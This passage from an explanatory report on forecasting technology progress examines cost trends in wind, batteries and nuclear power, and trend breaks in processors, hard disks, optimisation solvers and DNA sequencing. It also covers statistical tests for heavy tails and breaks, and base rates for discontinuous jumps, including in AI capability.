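Separating turbines from other costs greatly changes a long-range wind forecast. Total investment costs for wind have fallen about 3% a year, and extending that rate from 2023 to 2050 gives a 56% decline. If turbines and other costs each start at half the total, and only turbines get cheaper, the decline is 33%. Baumgärtner concludes that wind electricity will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and will cost $43 to $52 in 2050, compared with $3 to $15 for solar. Much of the solar range comes from using two different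 laws: Moore's law gives about $3, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 because production has to slow down eventually.

Nobody has yet been able to test the wind floor against later data. Baumgärtner tested forecasts of how far each country's non-equipment costs would differ from the global average. Two years ahead, the forecast and actual differences correlated at 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. For the global averages themselves, there are only two short records, too few for a meaningful test. The floor therefore rests on the assumption that a cost that has been flat for three decades will stay flat. Such assumptions deserve caution, because solar factory costs fell more than twice as fast after 2001 as before.

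### Lithium-ion batteries

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same method to cylindrical battery cells in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*. They estimate that a cell's cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour of storage in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s.

Fitting more electric charge into the same space accounted for about 38% of the decline in battery costs, making it a more dominant cause than any had been for solar modules. The capacity of a standard-sized cell rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, which spread the cost of its casing and manufacture over more stored energy. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the battery's positive electrode, contributed another 18%, and lower non-material costs 14%.

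Higher energy density, including better use of the available charge and a small rise in voltage, accounts for about 48% of the decline. A forecaster who extrapolated only material prices and factory operating costs would have missed nearly half of the decline. A component forecast therefore has to include performance as well as prices.

Some of the shares are uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues put the contribution of non-material costs at between 1% and 26%, because manufacturers published little about them. The breakdown also compares only two periods, so it can't be used to tell whether costs fell steadily or to test a forecast.

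Research and development accounts for about 54% of the decline in battery costs and 59% of the decline in solar module costs, while routine manufacturing experience accounts for only 2% and 7%. Larger factories and bulk purchasing account for most of the rest. Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, may still work well because a growing market pays for research and larger factories, but it could fail if production grew without them.

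### Experts and trend models

Another way to use knowledge of a technology's parts is to ask the people who work on it. In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask specialists for a range of possible future costs and how likely each is. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested such forecasts, along with extrapolations based on Moore's and Wright's laws, against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They made the extrapolations as if they were forecasting from various past years.

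The trend models' median forecasts were closer to actual costs than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. A well-calibrated range of this kind should contain about 90% of outcomes. Some of the technologies' costs are correlated, so the six comparisons amount to fewer than six independent tests.

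Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces. Such a change affects many technologies at once, so averaging forecasts across them would not remove the error. Experts may also still be too confident, since their forecasts for ten technologies in 2030 generally had narrower ranges than the models' forecasts.

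Other expert forecasts have also underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. In a 2020 survey, experts expected future wind costs to be half what they had predicted five years earlier. For electric truck batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that point to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price that battery packs reached in 2024.

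*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* instead projects $27 for 2050, based on a 28% price fall with each doubling of cumulative production. A fall from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, those doublings would take about six years, so the projection must assume that growth will slow sharply. Its accuracy depends on when growth slows as well as on the price trend.

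Forecasters often estimate such slowdowns by fitting an S-curve. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, another Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate the level at which growth will stop, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who puts this low estimate into Wright's law will also underestimate how far costs will fall. Wagenvoort corrects the bias by generating artificial growth records with a known final level, measuring how far the usual fit falls short, and adjusting the real estimate accordingly.

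The thesis draws on 120 historical growth records. Its 90% range for yearly solar generation in 2050 is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, which is wider than the range in Wagenvoort and colleagues' paper. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, and each doubling of it cut module costs by 20%, costs at the two ends of that range would differ by a factor of about three.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the main counterexample to these underestimates of progress. Its use grew about as rapidly in the 1970s as solar and wind power have recently, but its costs did not fall. US forecasts of those costs stayed far too low for decades, an error that a random-walk forecast would have tended to correct. A forecaster who assumed that more production must make a technology cheaper would have got even the direction of costs wrong.

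A nuclear plant has many parts that affect one another, which might explain the lack of progress. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that machines which carry large amounts of power are harder to divide into independent parts than computer chips are. The parts of these machines have to match closely, and side effects such as waste heat take up much of the design work. In McNerney and colleagues' model of trial and error, connections between parts slow improvement.

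That model cannot explain why costs rose, though, because it keeps only changes that make the design cheaper. The rise must have some other cause, such as new safety rules that builders have to follow whatever the expense. Connections between parts could then amplify the increase. If a new rule requires a thicker wall, for example, engineers may also have to redesign the foundations, pipes and cables around it.

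Gas turbines are evidence that complexity alone does not explain nuclear power's cost record. Like nuclear plants, they carry a lot of power and have closely connected parts, yet their price fell as production grew in the data that Ferioli and colleagues used. Nuclear plants also offer few chances to repeat and refine the same work, because builders assemble each one on site over several years, while a solar factory makes millions of nearly identical cells. Because of these differences, forecasters cannot use nuclear power's cost record to isolate the effect of its interacting parts.

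### Complexity and forecast error

A direct test of whether complexity makes forecasts worse would require measuring both the number of connected parts and the size of the forecast errors for the same technologies. None of the studies discussed so far does this. Basnet and Magee compared connections between parts with the rate of improvement, while Farmer and Lafond measured forecast errors but not complexity.

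Together, their results suggest that forecasts for complex technologies might have smaller absolute errors, because technologies with more connections tend to improve more slowly, and those that improve more slowly tend to be less volatile. This evidence is weak because Basnet and Magee's measure of connections is crude, and the sample in which Farmer and Lafond link slow improvement to low volatility leaves out nuclear power, the most obvious case of a complex technology with large errors.

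In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the trend models gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies (those built from many small repeated units) and higher costs for less modular ones. Actual costs in 2030 may partly show whether experts underestimate how much modularity lowers costs.

The number of parts is also partly the forecaster's choice. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It finds that different reasonable assumptions about which designs, regions and components share experience can lead to very different cost projections, even with the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built 10 gigawatts of electrolysers, including 1 gigawatt of a new design, and then build another 9 gigawatts of that design. Suppose also that cost falls by 20% each time cumulative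 production doubles. If the new design benefits only from its own production, which has grown tenfold, its cost falls by 52%. If it benefits equally from the production of all designs, which has grown only 1.9-fold, its cost falls by 19%.

Some researchers have used complexity to forecast the costs of technologies with little cost history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one such method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex each component's design is and how much it needs customising for each project, rather than to predict its cost. They then gave each component a range of learning rates typical of past technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual past costs by 83% to 100%.

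This is encouraging evidence that information about components can improve a forecast when the total has no long record. But the researchers ran the check after the costs were known, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones. The result also does not show whether the forecasts were less accurate for the more complex components.

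## When one component's trend breaks: processors, hard disks, optimisation software and DNA sequencing

A component's trend can stop or leap, and the effect on the whole technology depends on the other components. In a *substitution*, another component makes up for some or all of the lost progress. In a *stall*, none does, and the whole technology's progress slows by the amount the stopped component used to contribute.

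### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. In the 1990s, rising clock speeds were the main reason computing got faster. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reported that Intel's processors had become 75 times as fast in a decade, while their clock speed had risen 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, clock speed accounted for about 90% of the gain.

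Gelsinger, who worked at Intel, forecast that a processor in 2010 would have 1 billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz) and perform over 1 trillion operations a second. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap projected lower clock speeds. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) summarises its figures: 1.7 GHz in 2001, 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

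Clock speeds instead levelled off at 3 to 4 GHz in the mid-2000s. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes growth as stalled and treats one 4.7 GHz chip, IBM's POWER6, as a likely exception. Even compared with that chip, Gelsinger's forecast for 2010 was 4.3 to 6.4 times too high and the roadmap's was 2.4 times too high. An earlier Intel forecast was too low. In 1989 the company predicted just over 0.25 GHz for 2000, but by 2001 its Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz.

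The roadmap's committees had looked at what drove the trend and allowed for a slowdown. Clock speed had doubled with each generation of chips, and Kahng attributes half of that growth to smaller transistors and half to dividing the work into shorter steps. The steps could not get much shorter, so the committees forecast that clock speed would double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that, rather than every two. But they did not allow enough for heat and electric power. Gelsinger warned that extending every trend would require far too much power, but still forecast 20 to 30 GHz.

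The roadmap's figures were also partly targets for the industry's suppliers, but other people used them as predictions. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's work on the future of computing, takes its values for 2001 to 2016 from the 2002 edition of the roadmap. An error in one component forecast can spread this way to broader forecasts that appear to be independent.

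Gelsinger had listed the main substitutes before the plateau began: several processors on one chip, processors that switch between tasks while waiting for data, larger on-chip memory, and special-purpose hardware. Transistor counts kept rising, and Intel sold a six-core processor with more than 1 billion transistors in 2010. Some graphics processors (GPUs) sold that year could perform over 1 trillion operations a second. To do that, a chip would have needed 40 operations per cycle at 25 GHz, but it needed about 290 at 3.5 GHz, so most of the gain had to come from performing more operations at once.

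Software that could not divide its work among many processors gained much less. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same old program on a 0.87 GHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor running at 3.6 to 4.7 GHz. The newer machine was about 20 times as fast. Clock speed explains a factor of four or five, and more efficient processing and faster memory explain most of the rest. A 20-fold gain over two decades is about 16% a year, compared with 54% a year for Intel's processors in the 1990s.

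Training a neural network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which divide easily among thousands of small processors. AI therefore benefited much more from the shift to parallel processors than many other kinds of software did. A forecaster who used a single number for "computer performance" would have been wrong about either AI or the other software.

### Hard disks

In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) projected hard-disk storage to 2020 to see whether any newer kind of memory could compete with it. They assumed that areal density, the amount of data stored on each square inch of disk, would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40, or $1 a terabyte.

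Growth of 40% a year for 11 years is about 40-fold, so the forecast implies a capacity of about 1 terabyte in 2009 and 5.4 terabytes in 2014. The Register (2014) found that such drives still held only about 500 gigabytes per disk, or 1 terabyte in total. Capacity would have had to grow 85% a year to catch up by 2020. The drives did not catch up, and even in late 2022 the cloud storage company Backblaze was buying larger, 3.5-inch drives that held 16 terabytes.

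The price forecast was further off. In *Storage Media Update* (2020), on DSHR's Blog, the storage specialist David Rosenthal quotes about $27 a terabyte for conventional hard disks in November 2020, 27 times the forecast. A news report, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the forecast as more than 14 terabytes for the same $40, which would still make the actual price about nine times the forecast.

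An error band based on past volatility would also have been too narrow. For hard disks, Farmer and Lafond measured a drift of −0.58 and a volatility of 0.32 from 20 years of data. Backblaze paid about $114 a terabyte in 2009, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. Extending the old drift from there gives a price of 6 cents a terabyte in 2022. Backblaze paid about $14 that year, well above the top of the 95% band, which was about $4 even after allowing for autocorrelation of 0.63.

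A temporary shock can hide a lasting break in a trend that started before it. DSHR's Blog (2017) shows that the decline in hard disk prices slowed in 2010, before floods in Thailand disrupted production and raised prices in 2011. Many people expected the old trend to return once factories recovered, but by 2014 storage cost more than seven times what that trend implied.

When hard disk density stalled, cost per byte kept falling for other reasons, but more slowly. According to DSHR's Blog (2013), density gains had accounted for about three quarters of past falls in cost per byte, which were typically 30% to 40% a year. Without density gains, costs would have fallen by about 9% to 12% a year if the other savings had continued as before. Density was roughly flat for about four years up to 2020, and Backblaze's average cost fell about 15% a year between 2017 and 2022. A forecaster who had separated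 out density gains and estimated the trend without them would have come close.

Manufacturers had expected to replace the old recording method with ones that use heat or microwaves to write smaller bits. DSHR's Blog observed that by 2020 these methods had been imminent for a decade and still had not affected the mass market. With these delays, the industry's expected date for 100-terabyte drives slipped by 12 years in about a decade, from 2025 in the roadmap reported in Gamers Nexus' *100TB Hard Drives by 2025, Roadmap Says* (2014) to 2037 in a later one described in Slashdot's *60TB Hard Drives Arriving in 2028, According To Industry Roadmap*.

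Kryder and Kim's comparison with other kinds of storage was more accurate. They correctly concluded that hard disks would still be cheaper per terabyte than solid-state memory in 2020. Flash memory then cost around $85 a terabyte, about three times as much as hard disks, down from nearly ten times as much in 2009. Kryder and Kim had expected flash to reach its technical limits before 2020, but manufacturers kept increasing its density by stacking memory cells in layers, reaching 176 layers by November 2020.

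### Optimisation software

Optimisation software finds the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to schedule an airline's crews. In *linear programming*, the constraints and the goal are linear and the quantities can take fractional values. In *mixed-integer programming*, some quantities must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder to solve.

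Koch and colleagues separated the effects of hardware and algorithms by running programs from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old program with the fastest new one. They measured the hardware gain by running old programs on old and new machines.

| Source of the gain, about 2001 to 2020 | Linear programming | Mixed-integer programming |
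|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20× | 20× |
| Algorithms | 9× | 50× |
| Both together | 180× | 1,000× |
| Algorithms' share on a logarithmic scale | 42% | 57% |

Earlier progress had been much faster. Koch and colleagues cite Robert Bixby's finding that linear programming saw a thousandfold gain from machines and another from algorithms between 1987 and 2001. Extending that combined rate over 20 years would have predicted a gain of about 370 million-fold, some 2 million times the actual gain. The two studies used different test problems and machines, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, hardware and algorithms both appear to have slowed, so neither made up for the slowdown in the other.

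For mixed-integer programming, how far progress fell short of the trend depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites a 21-year trend in which better algorithms doubled speed every 13 months. Over 20 years, that rate gives a 360,000-fold gain, compared with Koch and colleagues' 50-fold. Part of the difference seems to be a real slowdown. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a software gain of 580,000-fold from 1991 to 2013, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015. If the two figures are comparable, annual growth fell from about 83% between 1991 and 2013 to 16% between 2013 and 2015.

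But Koch and colleagues' 50-fold figure covers only the 105 problems, out of 339, that both old and new programs could solve within a day. In one set of 240 problems, the old programs could not solve 149 within a day even on the modern computer. The new programs typically took less than two minutes on those 149. Including unsolved problems makes the result depend on the time limit. The gain on that set is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as ten times the 24-hour limit raises it to 1,647-fold.

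More computation could not have replaced most of this algorithmic progress. Giving the old programs 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more problems. Better algorithms made whole classes of problems solvable. In a related field, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared new programs on 20-year-old computers with old programs on new ones, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

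The end of rapid clock-speed growth also changed how hardware and algorithmic progress combined. A faster clock speeds up almost any program, but extra cores help mainly by letting a program explore many branches of a search at once, and most newer algorithms aim to reduce the number of branches. On four of the 13 hardest problems in one test, programs using a single thread were faster than those using eight threads. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithmic progress no longer reinforce each other as well as they once did.

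GPUs were also slow to help. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. GPUs were poorly suited to the work because they are best at processing dense blocks of numbers, and optimisation problems consist mostly of zeros. Researchers have since written GPU programs for linear programming, including cuPDLPx, which *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) cites. These programs use a different kind of algorithm, so the hardware was of little use until someone adapted the software to it.

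### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* shows a fall from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022. The most abrupt change came when the centres replaced their machines. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the estimates up to October 2007 are for the older Sanger method, and those from January 2008 are for second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments in parallel.

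The institute estimated a cost of about $7.1 million for October 2007, so costs had fallen about 35% a year since 2001. The table shows the costs a forecaster would have predicted by extending that rate, and later by extending the much faster rate that followed.

| Forecast made in | Past rate extended | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 35% fall a year (2001–2007) | $1.3 million in October 2011 | About $7,700 |
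| October 2011 | 82% fall a year (2007–2011) | $8 in October 2015 | About $1,200 |

The first forecast was about 170 times too high and the second about 150 times too low. After 2011, costs fell about 22% a year, more slowly than before the new machines arrived. The break was therefore a large one-time drop in costs over four years rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. By 2022, the forecast from 2007 would have been only 27 times too high.

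Past volatility would not have helped a forecaster in 2007 anticipate the break. Before it, yearly changes in log cost had a standard deviation of about 0.18. Even with autocorrelation of 0.63, the lower end of the 95% band for October 2011 would have been about $280,000. Farmer and Lafond's much higher volatility for DNA sequencing, 0.83, comes from a record that includes the break, so it was not available in 2007. Tracking new sequencing machines would have helped more, because second-generation machines first went on sale in 2005, more than two years before they appeared in the institute's figures.

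The meaning of "a genome" changed at the same time. Sanger machines read each part of the genome six times on average, while the estimates assume 30 times for the most common second-generation machines, whose fragments are shorter. Each genome needed five times as much raw data, so the cost per unit of DNA fell even faster than the cost per genome. The later estimates also assume that researchers already have a reference genome to guide the assembly, and they leave out most of the cost of analysing the results.

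### Comparing the misses

Logarithmic errors put the four cases on one scale. The first two rows use published forecasts, and the last two extend past rates.

| Quantity | Forecast | Actual | Error (natural log) | Response of other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed in 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | 3 to 4 GHz for most processors | −1.6 to −2.3 | Parallel processing took over for work that divides well |
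| Hard-disk price per terabyte in 2020 | $1 | $27 | +3.3 | Other cost cuts replaced part of the loss |
| Gain in linear-programming speed over 20 years | 370 million-fold | 180-fold | −14.5 | Hardware and algorithms both slowed |
| Cost of a genome in October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,700 | −5.1 | New machines replaced the old method |

Clock speed has the smallest error even though it stopped improving almost completely, partly because it had been growing more slowly than the other quantities. When a trend stops, the forecast error grows by one year's drift every year, so the fastest trends produce the largest errors. The error from ordinary random shocks grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so breaks are especially important in long forecasts.

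### Allowing for breaks in a forecast

A forecaster can begin by working out how much of the total growth each component contributes and what could replace it. A substitute deserves little weight in the forecast unless it already works outside the laboratory, suits the task and can arrive in time. Multicore processors met these conditions for some software. The new disk-recording methods were too late, and GPUs did not suit optimisation software until researchers changed the algorithms.

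A forecaster then needs a probability that each component's trend will break. The cases above do not provide one, because the trend broke in all of them. Farmer and Lafond's records include breaks, but Farmer and Lafond did not model those breaks separately. The forecaster therefore has to judge the probability, which should be higher when a component is close to a physical limit or when engineers do not know how to take the next step. For example, a forecaster could have counted the "red bricks" in the chip roadmap, which were requirements with no known solution.

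If the trends in six components each have an independent 3% chance of breaking each year, the chance that at least one breaks is 60% within five years and 84% within ten. With more components, a break somewhere becomes more likely, but each break usually affects a smaller share of the total.

The earlier example of effective compute shows how this widens the error band if we add a 10% chance each year that spending stops growing for the rest of a five-year forecast. The drifts are 0.3 for chip performance per dollar, 0.9 for spending and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. The table gives progress in years at the original trend rate, with independent shocks and known volatilities.

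| Assumption about spending | Chance that growth stops within five years | 95% range for progress after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops growing | 0% | 3.3 to 6.7 years' worth |
| 10% chance a year of stopping | 41% | 2.1 to 6.6 years' worth |
| Same, but half the time a substitute takes over at once | 23% | 2.5 to 6.6 years' worth |

The lower end of the range falls by more than a year's worth of progress, while the upper end barely moves. Raising the volatility would widen the range on both sides and miss this asymmetry. Without a substitute, the median also falls, from 5 years' worth of progress to about 4.6. If a substitute would take two years to arrive, the forecaster should subtract two years of that component's growth even in the cases where the substitute eventually succeeds.

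A separate allowance for breaks is appropriate only if the volatility was estimated from a period without them. Otherwise, the forecaster counts the same breaks twice. Breaks can also share a cause. For example, a shortage of electric power could limit both how many of their existing chips companies can run and how many new data centres they can build, so treating the two as independent would make the band too narrow.

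The forecast also needs to include some chance of a leap, particularly when a competing method is improving quickly but does not yet appear in the main record. Once a leap has begun, the forecaster has to decide whether it is a one-time gain or a lasting change in the rate of progress. The same question applies to the acceleration in AI capability since 2024. The DNA sequencing record suggests giving substantial weight to a return to roughly the old rate, even after four years of much faster progress.

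## Testing for heavy tails and more frequent surprises

A forecast can land far outside its error band for several reasons. The forecaster may have estimated volatility from too few years, which can make the band too narrow. More data helps with this. The yearly shocks may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which calls for a larger allowance for rare events. Or the trend may have broken, as it did for hard disks, in which case the forecast needs a new trend.

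### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | How it appears in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Short record | Extreme errors become rarer as forecasts use more past changes | Compare the errors with the Student t distribution for that record length |
| Heavy-tailed shocks | Isolated large changes, with similar drift before and after | Count large changes across many trends, each measured against its own volatility |
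| Structural break in drift | Errors in the same direction that grow with time | Fit separate trends before and after each possible date |

Even when yearly shocks are normal, 4% of errors exceed three estimated standard deviations if the forecaster estimates the standard deviation from only five past changes. The share falls to 1.5% with ten past changes and just over 0.5% with 30.

After a lasting change in drift, forecasts from the old trend tend to keep missing in the same direction. If shocks were independent, five yearly changes in a row would fall on the same side of the drift only one time in 16. Such runs are more common when good years tend to follow good years, so a run suggests a lasting change but does not prove one. Sparse data can also hide a run. The leap in DNA sequencing looks like a run of large changes in yearly data, but would look like a single extreme shock in data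 collected every five years.

Forecasters can also make shocks look heavy-tailed by pooling trends with different volatilities. Suppose half the trends have a volatility of 0.1 and half have 0.3, and all the shocks are normal. If the forecaster measures every shock against the pooled standard deviation of 0.22, about 1.3% of them exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a single normal distribution. A single trend whose volatility tripled halfway through its record would produce the same effect.

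### How little a short series can show

Under a normal distribution, a yearly change has about a 0.3% chance of being more than three standard deviations from the average. Under a heavy-tailed alternative, the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, the chance is 1.4%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such change is 3% under the normal distribution and 13% under the t distribution. Most ten-year records would therefore contain no such change under either distribution.

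If the forecaster calculates the standard deviation from the same ten changes, none of them can be more than three standard deviations from their average, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. In a sample of n values, the limit is (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, or 2.85 for ten values.

Pooling many trends gives the test more power. Suppose a forecaster has 300 independent yearly changes, knows each trend's volatility, and concludes that the tails are heavy if three or more changes exceed three standard deviations. This rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when shocks are normally distributed and detects the heavy-tailed distribution about 78% of the time. Farmer and Lafond had enough data for this kind of count, but their heavy-tail simulation compared average squared errors, which do not show how often extreme errors occur.

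For many forecasts, the choice between a normal and a heavy-tailed distribution hardly matters. At the volatility of transistors (0.24), a 95% band for the next year extends to a factor of about 1.6 either side of the forecast under both distributions. A 99.9% band extends to a factor of 2.2 under the normal distribution and 6.0 under the heavy-tailed one. Someone planning for a one-in-a-thousand event needs to consider both, because a short record is not enough to tell which is right.

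### Scanning for a break

A Chow test checks whether two separate trend lines fit a record much better than one. For N data points it calculates

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (N − 4))

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line and S₂ is the sum around two lines. A large F means that splitting the record removes much more error than the two extra parameters would be expected to remove by chance.

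Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied this test to AI models' skill at choosing experiments in AI research. Their main measure, the *compute multiplier*, is the computation that the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation that the model needed. They did not know the date of any break in advance, so they scanned for one:

1. They took each model's release date as a possible break, provided that at least three models fell on each side.
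2. They fitted separate lines before and after that date and calculated F.
3. They chose the date with the largest F.
4. They generated 3,000 artificial records with no break, using the errors around the single line, and ran the same scan on each.

The last step is necessary because the largest of many F values is often high by chance. For the compute multiplier, the scan found a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. F was 26.5, which fewer than one in 1,000 artificial records matched. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every three months after it.

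Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring how much computation each had used. The scan again peaked on 11 December 2025, but the evidence for a break was weak: F was only 7.2, and 12% of the artificial records reached a value at least that high. With the 17 models in the fit, an ordinary test of that one date would have given a p-value of about 0.008. A forecaster who picked the date after seeing the data and then used the ordinary test would have been far too confident that there was a break.

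Both measures come from the same runs. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the experts, but its final scores were only 1.14 times theirs. So forecasters can reach opposite conclusions about whether a break occurred, depending on which measure they use. The date of the break is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs, the break in the compute multiplier fell on 11 December only 48% of the time.

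Simpler tests can give many false alarms. Ho and colleagues looked for a point after which AI capability grew at least twice as fast as before. In simulated data with no acceleration, their test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the prior chance of a real acceleration were 20% and the test caught every one, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. The test did detect a real doubling of the growth rate quickly, within two to three months at moderate noise levels.

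### A survey of historical jumps

Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts examined 37 historical trends to learn how often technologies improve abruptly. They found ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than 100 years of progress at its earlier rate, and five more that advanced one by 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to make the departures clearly surprising.

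AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, some from social media and a public bounty and others from image searches for abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It then favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Of the 38 trends in the final count, 32% had at least one clear jump of over a century's progress. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend and accounted for 14% of total progress.

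The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been growing along a steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Jumps were more common in single features of a product than in broader measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. For example, nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per unit of explosive weight by about 7,000 years, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. We would expect this if a composite technology dilutes jumps in its parts. However, Grace notes that trends in basic physics, which might depend on fewer parts, were not especially prone to jumps, so the evidence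 is mixed.

Many jumps came with a lasting change in growth. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After a 1987 jump in the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it gives forecasters a reason to reconsider both the starting level and the drift after a jump.

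### A less selected base rate

Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list about the history of technology. The list's editors were probably not looking for jumps in progress, so the list should be less biased towards them. After reading briefly about each technology, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had big jumps.

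Sempere then assumed that a closer investigation would confirm a third of the big jumps, leaving four in 50, or 8%. A researcher from the AI Impacts project gave some support for the one-third figure in the comments on the post, reporting that the project had examined eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, all of them large and clear. Eight cases are too few to settle the fraction, and one person quickly judged which jumps counted as big.

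Among technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing, the first jump came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier. This suggests a yearly chance of roughly 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, or about 0.1% for one that may never jump. For AI, Sempere raised these figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large, clear jump and, if it does have one, a 2% chance each year, but called the adjustment unprincipled.

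### Why jumps look small on fast trends

AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same progress, minus the time that actually passed. In an example from Korzekwa (2020), the longest suspension span had been growing by 3.8 metres a year when the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres in 1931. That was over a century of progress at the earlier rate, though the record only about doubled.

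On a fast trend, a much larger jump would hardly register.

| Yearly growth | Years of progress in a tenfold jump | Jump worth ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 1.2-fold |
| 10% | 24 | 2.6-fold |
| 49% (AI chip performance per dollar) | 5.8 | 54-fold |
| Fourfold | 1.7 | About a million-fold |

One commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Its 10,000-fold lead would have equalled less than four years of growth in AI computation at the pace then. Similarly, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching to the Transformer design gave a sevenfold gain in efficiency, which is less than two years of algorithmic progress.

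The survey found no jump of more than ten years in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. AlexNet's success in image recognition can be compared with only two years of earlier competition results. These results do not rule out large surprises in AI progress, since even a very large surprise could fall below the ten-year threshold.

A test for heavy tails has to measure each surprise against the trend's volatility rather than in years of progress, which are useful for estimating how early an advance arrived.

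### How unevenly algorithms improve

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than in earlier algorithms.

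Just under half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The median family improved by 15% a year on problems with a million inputs and 28% on problems with a billion, because better algorithms save more work on larger problems.

These averages obscure long periods without improvement. After its first algorithm, a family improved only 1.44 more times on average. For example, the first method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to the cube of the list's length. Researchers reduced this to the square, then to slightly more than the length, and by 1982 to the length. They have not improved on that growth rate since. A forecaster in 1982 who extended the past five years' drift would have greatly overestimated later gains.

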